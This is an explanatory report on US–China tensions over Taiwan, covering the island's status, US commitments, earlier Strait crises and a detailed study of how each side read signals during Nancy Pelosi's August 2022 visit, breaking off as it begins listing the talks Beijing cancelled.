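# US–China tensions over Taiwan and the effect of AI on crisis stability

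## Taiwan's status and the commitments of Beijing, Washington and Taipei

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people that lies across a strait from southeastern China. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan, but it sells Taiwan weapons and does not say whether it would go to war to defend the island. Taiwan is the most likely cause of any war between the United States and China, and both countries are now building artificial intelligence (AI) into the systems that track ships and aircraft, propose targets and advise commanders. How dangerous that is depends first on what Beijing, Washington and Taipei have claimed and promised, often in deliberately vague wording.

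### A separate government since 1949

The Qing Empire, the last imperial state to rule China, took control of Taiwan in 1683 and ceded it to Japan in 1895 after losing a war. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the American, British and Chinese leaders promised to return the island to the Republic of China (ROC), founded by revolutionaries on the mainland in 1912. ROC troops took it over in October 1945. The Communist Party won the civil war that followed on the mainland and founded the People's Republic in 1949, while the defeated ROC government, under the Kuomintang (KMT, or Nationalist Party), retreated to Taiwan. No peace treaty ended the war, and the People's Republic has never governed the island.

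The separation might have been short, because in January 1950 President Harry Truman indicated that the United States would not stand in Beijing's way if it tried to take Taiwan. Truman changed course in June, after the Korean War broke out, and ordered the US Seventh Fleet to prevent any attack, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025). Washington and Taipei signed a mutual defence treaty in 1954. The United States went on recognising the ROC as the legal government of all China for almost thirty years, though the ROC held none of the mainland.

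That position became hard to keep in the 1970s. In October 1971 the United Nations General Assembly, in Resolution 2758, gave China's seat to the PRC. President Richard Nixon, who wanted Beijing as a partner against the Soviet Union, visited China in 1972. On 1 January 1979 Washington switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing.

Taiwan also became a democracy. The KMT lifted martial law in 1987, voters chose their president directly for the first time in 1996, and the presidency has passed peacefully between parties three times since 2000. The KMT and the Chinese Communist Party might once have struck a bargain between themselves, but any bargain would now have to be acceptable to Taiwan's voters.

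### Beijing's claim and its reasons for keeping force available

Under its one-China principle, Beijing claims that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the PRC government is its sole legal government. Chinese officials trace the claim to the Cairo Declaration and maintain that Resolution 2758 settled it internationally. Taiwan's government replies that the resolution, which does not mention Taiwan, decided only who represents China at the United Nations.

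Xi Jinping, China's leader, has promised to "strive for peaceful reunification" while declaring that China "will never promise to renounce the use of force". The Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua (2026) reported that on 12 November 2026 Xi again called unification a historic mission that Beijing pursues by peaceful means. Beijing refuses to rule out force because it sees Taiwan as the unfinished part of a civil war, and fighting there as an internal matter, not an attack on another state. It also argues that the threat deters separatists and their foreign supporters, and that giving it up would remove the main obstacle to a declaration of independence.

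China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 requires the state to use "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes in fact, if a major event occurs that would bring secession about, or if the possibilities of peaceful unification run out. Beijing alone would judge whether they had run out, so outsiders have no threshold they can check. The government has also raised the stakes in its official language, calling a resolution of the Taiwan question "indispensable for the realization of China's rejuvenation" in a 2022 white paper. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* cites this phrase alongside Xi's objective of unification by 2049, the PRC's centenary.

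### What Washington has and has not promised

The American position rests on three joint communiqués with Beijing, one statute and a set of private assurances to Taipei. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it, and "does not challenge that position". In the communiqué of December 1978, it recognised the PRC as the sole legal government of China but again only acknowledged "the Chinese position" on Taiwan.

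Beijing's one-China principle holds that Taiwan is part of China. Under its own one-China policy, the United States recognises the PRC as the government of China but only acknowledges the claim to Taiwan, and it takes no position on who has sovereignty over the island. It conducts unofficial relations with Taiwan through a nonprofit corporation, the American Institute in Taiwan, whose Taipei office does much of the work of an embassy. The PRC asserts that every country with which it has diplomatic relations has accepted its principle. Congress has disputed this in legislation and has urged European governments to stress how their own policies differ from Beijing's principle.

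Some members of Congress portrayed the 1979 switch as a betrayal, and Congress responded that April with the Taiwan Relations Act. Under the Act the United States "will make available" the arms and services that Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability", and its policy section specifies arms "of a defensive character". Congress also declared that any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, would be of "grave concern", and that the United States would maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The Act does not promise that the United States would use that capacity. The 1954 treaty, which did contain a defence commitment, lapsed at the start of 1980.

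Arms sales soon became the main dispute with Beijing. In the third communiqué, of August 1982, the United States said that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan, that sales would not exceed their recent level, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. It made these statements with Beijing's "fundamental policy" of peaceful reunification "in mind". A month earlier, President Ronald Reagan had authorised a message to Taiwan's president containing the Six Assurances. The United States had not agreed to set an end date for arms sales, to consult Beijing about them beforehand, to mediate, to revise the Taiwan Relations Act or to take a position on sovereignty, and it would never press Taiwan to negotiate.

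It is doubtful that the assurances bind later presidents. Susan Lawrence's Congressional Research Service report *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) compares the verbs in the three official texts. In the original cable, five of the six assurances are in the past tense, so they can be read as only a report on the 1982 talks.

Whether Washington consults Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan came into question in May 2026, when President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed the sales "in great detail". In a television interview, he said a $14 billion arms package was "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June that "we don't consult with the Chinese on these sales" and that policy had not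 changed. The administration had announced an $11 billion package, the largest ever, in December 2025.

The Act does not say whether American forces would fight, and this is the basis of the policy of strategic ambiguity. Beijing has to reckon with American intervention, while Taipei cannot count on it if it provokes a war by declaring independence. Presidents have strained this policy from both sides. Joe Biden said more than once that the United States would defend Taiwan. When reporters asked Trump about this in May 2026, he said that only one person knew the answer and that he had not given it to Xi either. Taken literally, this was more ambiguous than Biden's pledges, but it unsettled Taipei because Trump was bargaining over arms and had accused Taiwan's president of wanting independence and a war with American backing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing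 the Strategy* (2026) criticises these remarks but concludes that Trump's words on Taiwan have seldom become policy, and that Congress and working-level officials favour continuity.

Beijing also wants Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwan independence, instead of that it "does not support" it. The change would commit the United States against independence, while the current wording only withholds its backing. Trump used the current wording when he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* notes that Xinhua did not quote him at greater length.

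### The Strait, the median line and the identification zone

The Taiwan Strait is about 180 kilometres wide on average and about 130 at its narrowest. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour can cross the narrowest part in under ten minutes, while a landing ship at 15 knots needs nearly five hours. Taiwan also governs the Penghu islands in the Strait, and Kinmen and Matsu just off the mainland coast. Kinmen is about 10 kilometres from the Chinese city of Xiamen. The Taiwan Relations Act defines Taiwan as the main island and Penghu, so the limited American commitments do not clearly extend to Kinmen and Matsu, the islands Beijing could seize most easily.

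An American general drew the median line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s to keep Chinese and Taiwanese aircraft apart. No treaty established it and Beijing never formally accepted it, but for decades both sides' aircraft and ships mostly stayed on their own side. This gave each side a few more minutes of warning and made crossings rare enough to be a meaningful signal. Chinese aircraft have crossed routinely since August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei.

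Territorial airspace extends 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast. News reports often confuse it with an air defence identification zone, a much larger area in which a government asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. Governments declare such zones on their own authority, and foreign military aircraft may lawfully fly through the international airspace inside them. Taiwan's zone dates from the 1950s and on paper covers part of the Chinese mainland, so Taiwan's defence ministry concentrates on flights that cross the median line of the Taiwan Strait or enter the zone's southwestern part. Such flights put pressure on Taiwan's air force without entering Taiwan's territorial airspace.

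### Three earlier crises

In September 1954 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, began shelling Kinmen, where the ROC had been massing troops. Washington and Taipei were moving towards their defence treaty at the time. The United States signed the treaty in December, Congress then authorised the president to use force to protect Taiwan and Penghu, and the Eisenhower administration hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. The crisis ended in the spring of 1955, when the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai offered talks and the shelling stopped. By then the PLA had taken some smaller islands further north.

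Beijing began a much heavier bombardment of Kinmen on 23 August 1958, trying to cut off the garrison and test how far the US commitment extended. US warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys, and the blockade failed. In October Beijing announced a pause, then began a ritual of shelling on alternate days that lasted until 1979.

The third Taiwan Strait crisis began after Washington granted Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to speak at Cornell University in June 1995, which Beijing took as support for independence. The PLA fired missiles into waters near Taiwan that summer and again in March 1996, just before the island's first direct presidential election. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, Lee won the election, and the Chinese exercises ended.

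### The 2027 goal

China could do little about the American carriers in 1996, but its military power has grown steadily since. In 2020 the Communist Party set 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding, as the target date for a stage of military modernisation that includes "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for war that relies on AI. American officials say that Xi has also told the PLA to be ready by 2027 to seize Taiwan if ordered.

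The 2027 readiness order sets what China's armed forces must be able to do by that year. William Burns, who described the order in 2023 as director of the CIA, said it did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or in any other year. Many nevertheless took 2027 for an invasion date. In American debate, the date became linked with a 2021 warning by Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, and commentators began to speak of a "Davidson window", according to Fox News.

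The Pentagon judged in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, Defense News (2026) reported. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan" an invasion in 2027 and have no fixed timeline. They added that Chinese officials consider an amphibious assault extremely difficult, especially if the United States intervenes, according to Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The two assessments are compatible because the Pentagon was describing capability and the agencies were describing intention, which is harder to observe and can change faster. By October 2026, Reuters reported, US officials thought an invasion unlikely before 2028, citing the damage that anti-corruption purges had done to the PLA's readiness and Beijing's interest in Taiwan's 2028 election.

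### Taiwan's parties and the defence budget

The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held the presidency since 2016, regards Taiwan as already sovereign. Former president Tsai Ing-wen argued that Taiwan need not declare independence because it is already independent. President Lai Ching-te, who took office in May 2024, speaks of "the threat of annexation from China" and prioritizes cooperation with the United States. The Kuomintang (KMT) wants to lower tension through engagement and stays open to eventual unification with a democratic China. Under President Ma Ying-jeou (2008–16), it dealt with Beijing on the basis of the "1992 Consensus", by which both sides accept that there is one China but differ over what "China" means. Beijing cut off official contact in 2016 because Tsai would not endorse that formula. The smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) presents itself as a centrist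 alternative. For years, voters have preferred the status quo to either unification or a declaration of independence.

The KMT is divided. Its chair, Cheng Li-wun, met Xi in April 2026 and used language close to Beijing's. Lu Shiow-yen and Han Kuo-yu, who are more likely presidential candidates than Cheng, travelled to the United States the same year and spoke of the Chinese threat and the value of American arms.

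These differences affect military funding because the legislature must approve it. Taiwan's constitution lets legislators cut the cabinet's spending proposals but not raise them, so a president without a majority needs opposition votes to fund a weapons programme. The KMT, two allied independents and the TPP hold 62 of the 113 seats. In November 2025 Lai's government proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion) on top of ordinary spending. After six months of deadlock the legislature approved NT$780 billion (about $25 billion) by 59 votes to none, with 48 DPP members abstaining, and limited it to American systems, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. According to Sean Lin (2026) of Focus Taiwan, NT$300 billion pays for arms that Washington approved in December 2025 and NT$480 billion is for a later American package. Trump put the later package on hold, so more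 than 60 percent of the money depends on a decision in Washington. The approved budget includes nothing for the Taiwanese-made weapons in Lai's proposal.

The DPP argued that the cuts would leave gaps in the island's defences and damage American trust. Opposition legislators answered that preventing inflated spending is their job. Many in Washington saw Taiwan as an ally unwilling to pay for its own survival. Liao and Marcrum (2026) call this an oversimplification in *Between Beijing and the Budget*, and the bargaining inside the KMT supports them. According to the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, Cheng had wanted only NT$380 billion, while other KMT legislators had wanted NT$800 billion. The result was close to the higher figure.

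Ordinary budgets face the same contest. The legislature passed the 2026 budget in August 2026, after a record 266-day delay. For 2027 the cabinet has requested NT$1.1225 trillion for defence, or 3.01 percent of GDP, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet approves 2027 budget proposal* (2026). In a first review on 2 and 3 December 2026, a committee cut only about NT$76 million but froze about NT$21.45 billion, roughly 2 percent of the total, according to KMT legislator Ma Wen-chun. Ma told the Taiwanese outlet UDN that this money stays in the budget but frozen until the defence ministry explains how it will spend it. Ma also wants to withhold funds for further submarines until the prototype passes its sea trials. Lai responded on 5 December that strengthening the island's defences is not a provocation, according to the Indian daily Amar Ujala (2026).

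In local elections on 28 November 2026, the DPP won 10 of the 22 mayoral and county posts, up from five in 2022, and the KMT won 11 (Hindustan Times, *Taiwan's ruling party secures decade-best result in local polls*, 2026). The campaigns were mostly about housing and other domestic issues. The balance in the legislature will stay the same until January 2028, when Taiwan elects a new legislature and a president, so Lai will have to bargain with the opposition over defence for nearly all of the present term.

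## The August 2022 Pelosi visit and how each side read the other

Haenle and Sher (2022), in *How Pelosi's Taiwan Visit Has Set a New Status Quo*, judge that Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei on 2 and 3 August 2022 raised tension in the Taiwan Strait to its highest level in nearly thirty years. As Speaker of the House, Pelosi was second in line to the presidency, after the vice-president. Officials in Washington treated Newt Gingrich's 1997 visit, the last by a Speaker, as a precedent. Chinese officials argued that the US–China communiqués allow only unofficial relations between the United States and Taiwan, so someone of her rank should not visit, and that Gingrich's visit did not make hers acceptable.

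### From April to the landing

Pelosi first planned to visit Taiwan in April. The timeline in *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) begins on 6 April, when a Japanese television network reported the plan. A day later the Speaker's spokesman announced that she had tested positive for Covid-19 and would postpone her tour of Asia. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman demanded that she cancel the visit outright.

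In May 2022, Washington gave Beijing some reason to wonder whether US policy on Taiwan was changing. Early that month the State Department removed from its Taiwan fact sheet the sentence saying that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, then restored it on 28 May without explaining either change. On 23 May, President Joe Biden said yes when a reporter asked whether he would get involved militarily to defend Taiwan. Officials insisted both times that policy had not changed, as Glaser (2022) recounts in *US-China Relations Sink Further Amid Another Taiwan Strait Crisis*.

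On 19 July the Financial Times reported that Pelosi would visit Taiwan in August. When a reporter asked about the trip the next day, Biden said that "the military thinks it's not a good idea right now" and that he did not know its status (Biden 2022, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Upon Arrival at Joint Base Andrews*). Glaser doubts that the military went that far, and thinks officers more likely laid out the risks without making a recommendation. The Hill reported that on 21 July Pelosi said Biden had not spoken to her directly about the trip, and that she declined to confirm the trip, citing security. Meanwhile, administration officials were meeting privately with Pelosi and her staff to discuss the dangers.

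Biden and Xi Jinping spoke by telephone for about two hours and twenty minutes on 28 July. By China's account, Xi warned that "those who play with fire will perish by it". Biden told Xi that American policy on Taiwan had not changed. In the White House's *Background Press Call on President Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2022), an official refused to discuss what they had said about Pelosi, but pointed out that nobody had announced a trip, that it was "her decision", and that Congress is a "separate and coequal branch of government". A senior White House official gave the Washington Post a fuller account, which Glaser repeats. Xi reportedly asked Biden to find a way to prevent the visit. Biden told him that Congress was independent and that he would not intervene, and reportedly advised him against any provocative response.

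On 29 July Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese nationalist newspaper Global Times, wrote on Twitter that it would be an invasion if American fighters escorted Pelosi's plane into Taiwan. He said the PLA would then have the right to drive the aircraft away with warning shots and obstructive manoeuvres, and added, "If ineffective, then shoot them down."

The itinerary Pelosi's office published on 31 July listed Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea and Japan, but not Taiwan. On 1 August China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, called the possible visit dangerous and provocative. The same day John Kirby, a White House national security spokesman, said Beijing had no reason to turn it into "some sort of crisis", and described the military steps Washington expected China to take.

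Pelosi landed in Taipei at about 22:40 local time on 2 August. Forty minutes later the PLA's Eastern Theater Command announced joint operations around the island, beginning that night. The next day Pelosi met President Tsai Ing-wen, visited the legislature, and flew out in the evening.

### The drills, the missiles and the postponed test

The main exercise began on 4 August, after Pelosi had left, with live fire in six zones around Taiwan. Analysts at Diplomat Risk Intelligence, in *Pelosi Visits Taiwan and China Responds* (2022), interpreted the layout as a rehearsal for a blockade. The PLA listed "joint blockade" among the tasks it was practising.

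That afternoon China fired ballistic missiles into the zones. Governments disagreed on how many:

- Japan counted nine. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2022) listed each launch between 14:56 and 16:08 Japanese time, with flights of roughly 350 to 700 kilometres. Five missiles came down southwest of the Japanese island of Hateruma, inside Japan's exclusive economic zone (EEZ), and four of those five had flown over Taiwan's main island. The other four fell southwest of Taiwan, north of it, and near the Japanese island of Yonaguni but outside the EEZ.
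- Taiwan counted 11, all from the Dongfeng series, according to Taiwan's Presidential Office, in *Presidential Office calls on China to exercise restraint* (2022).
- The United States gave "an estimated 11". Kirby announced the figure in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2022).
- The PLA's spokesman, Senior Colonel Shi Yi, spoke of several types of missile with conventional warheads, and said that all had hit their targets, China Daily reported.

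The difference between Japan's count of nine missiles and Taiwan's count of 11 may be due to timing. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, in *Press release of the Ministry of National Defense* (2022), put the launches between 13:56 and 16:00 Taipei time (an hour behind Japan). That period ends 52 minutes after the last launch on the Japanese list, so two more missiles could have been launched in between. Accounts of the overflights also differ. Glaser writes that at least five missiles passed over Taiwan, while Japan's launch-by-launch record supports four. Taiwan's defence ministry at first would not say whether any had, only that it had tracked the missiles and that they posed no danger, according to Focus Taiwan's *Defense ministry stays quiet on PLA missiles flying over Taiwan*.

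An EEZ is a belt of sea, up to 200 nautical miles wide, in which a coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources. It is not territory, so the missiles did not strike Japan, but Japan's defence minister said no Chinese missile had landed in the country's EEZ before. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying replied that the two countries had never delimited their waters in the area, so China did not accept that the drills had entered a Japanese zone (Joshi, 2022).

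At his 4 August briefing, Kirby condemned the launches and said the aircraft carrier USS Ronald Reagan would stay in the area longer than planned. American ships and aircraft would pass through the Taiwan Strait in the coming weeks. The United States would also postpone that week's scheduled test of a Minuteman III, its land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Kirby described the delay as what a responsible nuclear power does to reduce the risk of miscalculation, and said the test would still happen. The Pentagon had also called off a Minuteman test in March to avoid adding to tension with Russia over Ukraine, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon again delays nuclear missile test* (2022).

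On 5 August Beijing cancelled or suspended eight channels of talks and cooperation with Washington. It extended the drills beyond their planned four days, and on 10 August it published its first white paper on Taiwan in more than two decades. About six hours later the PLA declared the exercises complete.

### What insiders on each side recalled

Scobell and colleagues worked in two teams, one at the US Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded, and the other at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government. They studied signals, which are statements or actions meant to tell another government what one's own will do. They wanted to know how accurately policymakers in each country interpret the other's signals, and whether those interpretations drive a cycle of action and reaction.

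The Shanghai team drafted a timeline of public events from April to August 2022, and the American team revised and expanded it. USIP then interviewed more than a dozen Americans, and SIIS interviewed about as many Chinese. All were policymakers or analysts who spoke on condition of anonymity. Interviewees studied the timeline, chose the events they thought mattered most and explained why. Interviewers also asked which events were meant as signals, whether the signals had worked, and which actions by one side had provoked the other. Each team analysed its own interviews before the two exchanged results, and the published text presents their conclusions separately.

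These interviews are good evidence of how well-placed people in each capital explain the episode and where they disagree with their own colleagues, but weaker evidence of what anyone believed in August 2022. The interviewees knew that nobody had been hurt, and at least some spoke more than a year later, since they mention events of August 2023. Several Americans said that in retrospect they saw little risk of conflict, but that they "didn't think so at the time". The printed timeline may also have influenced their answers, because an event on a list looks more like a signal than it did among a day's news. Because no interviewee is named, readers cannot tell an official who sat in the meetings from a scholar who followed them in the press.

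Recollections of the visit need checking against the record. One American recalled that Beijing moved no aircraft into the area until Pelosi's plane had left Taiwan, but the PLA's notice, *Eastern Theatre Command conducts joint-military operations around Taiwan Island*, describes naval and air drills on three sides of the island from the night she arrived. Testimony is probably most credible when it embarrasses the speaker's own side, as when someone admits to having missed something.

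The American interviewees mostly agreed that neither government wanted a fight. They pointed out that the visit's postponement from April had given Beijing nearly four months to prepare, and one thought the PLA would have held a large exercise that summer in any case. They believed that China had used the visit to make a higher level of military activity normal. Most also thought that Chinese leaders had misunderstood the separation of powers in Washington, though some suspected "willful ignorance".

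Chinese interviewees generally thought their own government's signals had been consistent and Washington's confused. The foreign ministry, the PLA, the legislature and other Chinese bodies had all opposed the visit in the same terms. Pelosi had never publicly confirmed the trip, members of Congress had disagreed about it, and the president had cited the military's doubts while claiming not to know the plan. A few interviewees found the American signals clear. Others criticised Beijing's messages as so uniform that the Americans could learn nothing more from them. The Chinese interviewees regarded China's military drills as the clearest signal.

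Both groups, in other words, thought that their own side had made itself plain.

### Four parts of a signal

The USIP team divides a signal into the message, the messenger, the mode of transmission and the intended audience, and the August episode included a failure in each.

Some Chinese interviewees described the white paper of 10 August as reassurance to accompany the drills, showing that Beijing was ready to deter by force but still wanted peaceful unification. Most of the American interviewees overlooked it, and one who did notice it thought Beijing's position had hardened. That American had grounds for the view, because Beijing had promised in its 1993 and 2000 white papers not to station troops or officials on Taiwan after unification, and Glaser notes that the 2022 paper omitted the promise. The Chinese interviewees also disagreed about the paper's purpose. Some complained that publishing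 it during the exercises had weakened the military message, and that it contained nothing new and so hardly counted as a signal.

Chinese interviewees also said they had not understood the postponement of the missile test as a signal until American participants explained it at a "track 2" meeting, an unofficial dialogue among scholars and former officials. This was partly because Kirby had announced the delay in the same statement as the carrier's extended stay and the coming transits of the Strait, and had promised that the test would go ahead soon. Some American interviewees concluded more broadly that neither government gets credit for what it chooses not to do.

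A government can also read a signal into an act that was not meant as one. Interviewees on both sides doubted that Beijing had intended a signal by landing missiles in Japan's EEZ. The Chinese interviewees were unanimous, and some cited as proof that their foreign ministry had discussed the matter only when a foreign journalist asked. One American speculated that PLA targeting officers had used an inaccurate map. That is hard to believe, because by Japan's account the five missiles fell inside a zone that China had announced in advance, and Japan's chief cabinet secretary had pointed out on 3 August that the announced zones overlapped the EEZ (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2022). Beijing may not have intended a signal to Tokyo, but it knew of Japan's objection before it fired.

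Hu Xijin's tweet was hard to interpret because it was unclear whether he spoke for the Chinese government. Hu had retired as an editor and held no office, but Chinese interviewees said that people widely regard his remarks as semi-official. Some American interviewees said that Washington had treated the threat as a credible indication of official thinking and adjusted its military planning. One believed that the Chinese government had given Hu information to reword and post, and that he had then exaggerated what China would do. Others doubted that the tweet was a signal. Interviewees in Shanghai were just as divided over whether Hu had spoken for anyone, though they agreed that he had influenced what the Chinese public expected. Haenle and Sher cite early reports that some of the public was disappointed when Pelosi's plane landed unharmed.

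Chinese interviewees took Zhang Jun's statement at the United Nations as a sign that Beijing's anger had risen. Zhang was a serving ambassador and president of the Security Council that month, and they thought it rare for their UN envoy to speak on the subject. The American interviewees attached no significance to the statement, and Washington paid more attention to a retired editor than to Zhang.

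Even a private call between Biden and Xi on 28 July left people in both countries with incompatible accounts of it. Some Chinese interviewees reasoned that Xi would not have spoken to Biden unless the two sides had already agreed that Pelosi would not visit Taiwan. Others saw the call as an attempt to manage a crisis that both leaders expected. Some Americans thought Biden had made clear that he would do nothing to stop her, while others thought Beijing had left the call expecting him to try.

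The way the call was arranged does not support the inference that it implied a deal. According to the White House, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had proposed the call in mid-June, a month before the press reported the August trip, and the Chinese side had suggested the date. But the American side had done little to discourage the inference. Eight days before the call, Biden had publicly distanced himself from the trip, and some American interviewees thought Beijing might have taken this as reassurance.

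The intended audience of Beijing's warnings is hard to determine. The decision to travel was Pelosi's, but Chinese officials directed most of their protests at the executive branch. One American interviewee thought the main target was Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, although Chinese officials had also called Pelosi's office. Since most of the warnings went to people who could not order the Speaker to stay home, the USIP team concluded that they were largely performative. In its view, Chinese officials did not expect to stop the visit, but wanted to show Xi, the Chinese public, Taiwan and Washington how firmly they opposed it.

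The Shanghai team rejects this reading, arguing that presidents have persuaded Congress before, as Bill Clinton did when he personally lobbied undecided members to grant China permanent normal trade relations. The team adds that silence would have suggested weak opposition, and that so many Chinese institutions spoke because the whole government held the position. The two explanations can both be partly true, since an official can repeat a warning in the faint hope that it works and also because superiors are listening. Anonymous interviews are poorly suited to separating these motives.

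The two sides also read other governments' statements differently. On 3 August the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of leading industrial democracies, said there was no justification for using a visit as a pretext for aggressive military activity. American interviewees thought such support for Taiwan steadied the situation. Chinese interviewees thought Washington had organised its allies to gang up on China and turn an internal matter into an international one, which made a strong military response more necessary. According to the Embassy of Japan in China, a Chinese vice foreign minister protested to Japan's ambassador about the G7 statement on 4 August. The ambassador responded with Japan's own complaints, demanding an end to the drills and raising the missiles that had landed in the EEZ.

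Taiwan is almost absent from the study. The researchers left its actions off the timeline to keep the project manageable, and the SIIS team in Shanghai does not regard Taiwan as a third party. SIIS nonetheless argues that the deeper disagreement was about Taipei. Washington saw the Tsai government as a moderate defender of the status quo, while Beijing saw it as edging towards independence with American help. On this account, China understood the American signals well enough but disliked the policy behind them, so clearer signalling could not have resolved the disagreement.

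### A crisis, a scare or a manufactured crisis

The American interviewees disagreed about whether the episode was a crisis. Some thought it was, because rhetoric and military activity had risen sharply, the status quo had changed, and the encounter could have escalated. Agencies in Washington had handled it as one. Others had never expected a war. One said that, unlike in 1995–96, "the end game was written into the beginning", and another preferred the phrase "Pelosi scare". A third said it had not felt like a crisis in Taiwan, perhaps because Tsai's government had been careful not to call it one.

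The phrase "manufactured crisis" has been used in two ways. The interviewee in the study who used it meant that both governments had seized the chance to reset their positions on Taiwan. Asia News Network's *Chinese foreign ministry slams US envoy over Pelosi's visit* (2022) reported that Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing, used it that August to blame only China, which he said had overreacted. Kirby likewise said that China was using the visit as a "pretext" for military pressure.

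Chinese officials made the same accusation against the United States. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying said the US government should have reined in its third-ranking official but had instead "connived" at the provocation, which she said was the root cause of the tension (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on August 3, 2022*, 2022). Four days later, Wang Yi, then foreign minister, went further, accusing Washington of orchestrating the visit and of habitually creating problems and then using them for strategic ends, in this case to strengthen its forces in the region (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi*, 2022).

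The evidence that the Biden administration orchestrated the visit is weak. Biden had publicly mentioned the military's doubts, officials had briefed Pelosi on the risks, and the carrier Wang may have meant was already in the region and was back at its base in Japan by 18 August. Glaser reports that some American officials had wanted a more forceful military response, but the administration chose not to mount one in those weeks.

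The American charge that Beijing used the visit as a pretext has more evidence behind it, since the PLA announced its operations within an hour of the landing and kept up much of the pressure afterwards. But a government that sincerely opposed the visit would also have prepared a response in advance. Beijing had spent weeks demanding that the trip not take place, reportedly at levels up to Xi himself, and Chinese interviewees recalled their frustration that diplomatic warnings had not worked, which fits poorly with a government hoping for an excuse. Beijing probably wanted to prevent the visit and, when that failed, got as much military advantage from it as it could.

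The disagreement over the word also reflects different ideas about where the danger lay. American interviewees worried about accidents, such as a missile going astray or a collision in the air. The Chinese interviewees described the drills as a demonstration of "situation control", which had prevented a short-term escalation. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Taiwan Strategy After the Nancy Pelosi Visit* (2022), a conservative American commentary, argues that Beijing seems to believe the participants always remain in control of a crisis, and expects anyone who wants less risk to concede. This is a hostile critic's inference from China's behaviour, but the Chinese interviews lend it some support. The drills still carried a risk of accident, since a missile that failed over Taiwan could have killed people whatever the launch crews intended.

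Haenle and Sher explain how the crisis could have arisen without either government planning it. Each side believed it was responding to changes the other had begun, and saw its own actions as reaffirming existing policy and the other's as departing from it. Domestic politics rewarded toughness in both countries. Observers expected Xi to secure a third term at the Communist Party congress in October 2022, and the Democrats faced midterm elections in a country where Taiwan was popular.

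### Whether Biden could have stopped the trip

Biden had no legal authority to forbid a Speaker to travel, and the White House said so repeatedly. Chinese officials regarded this as an evasion. China Daily's *US claims on Pelosi visit rejected* gave the legal argument that the executive, legislature and judiciary are all parts of the US government, which had promised in the communiqués to keep its relations with Taiwan unofficial. The argument has some force in international law, where a state is responsible for the acts of all its organs, but it does not change the constitutional limits on the president's power over Congress. Washington also denied that a visit by legislators breached the communiqués.

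Biden did have less formal means of stopping the visit. In *Jeffrey Sachs*, Deng (2022) reported the American economist's view that the president, as commander in chief, could simply have refused Pelosi a military aircraft. The administration instead took responsibility for her safety. Kirby said on 4 August that "our job was to make sure that she had a safe and secure visit". Beijing saw this assistance as sponsorship of the visit.

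Biden could also have personally pressed Pelosi not to go. American interviewees said he probably chose not to because she was determined to go and unlikely to yield, and because he needed her to pass his domestic legislation. Twenty-five Republican senators had also publicly praised her decision, so openly trying to block the trip would have opened him to accusations of bowing to Beijing. Some former US officials apparently told Chinese contacts that Biden could have spoken to her directly, and one interviewee feared this had misled Beijing into thinking that pressure on the White House would work.

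Chinese interviewees were also split. Some accepted that the separation of powers prevented Biden from influencing Congress. Others said that the executive has leverage under certain conditions, and cited the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. McCarthy had said he would visit Taiwan if he became Speaker, but in April 2023 he met Tsai in California instead. These interviewees believe the administration worked privately to bring this about. If so, it used persuasion that Biden had been unwilling to use on Pelosi. The Shanghai team believes the military pressure of the August 2022 drills made Washington restrain Congress, after months of diplomatic warnings had failed to do so.

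## What changed after the visit: cancelled talks and constant military pressure

The PLA declared its drills complete on 10 August 2022, but relations did not return to what they had been in July. Beijing had closed the regular channels between the US and Chinese militaries, and one stayed closed for two years. PLA aircraft also kept crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese aircraft and ships now operate near Taiwan almost every day.

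### Eight channels closed, and their return

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), issued on 5 August, lists three cancellations and five suspensions:

1. Cancelled: talks between theatre commanders, the officers who run operations in a region.
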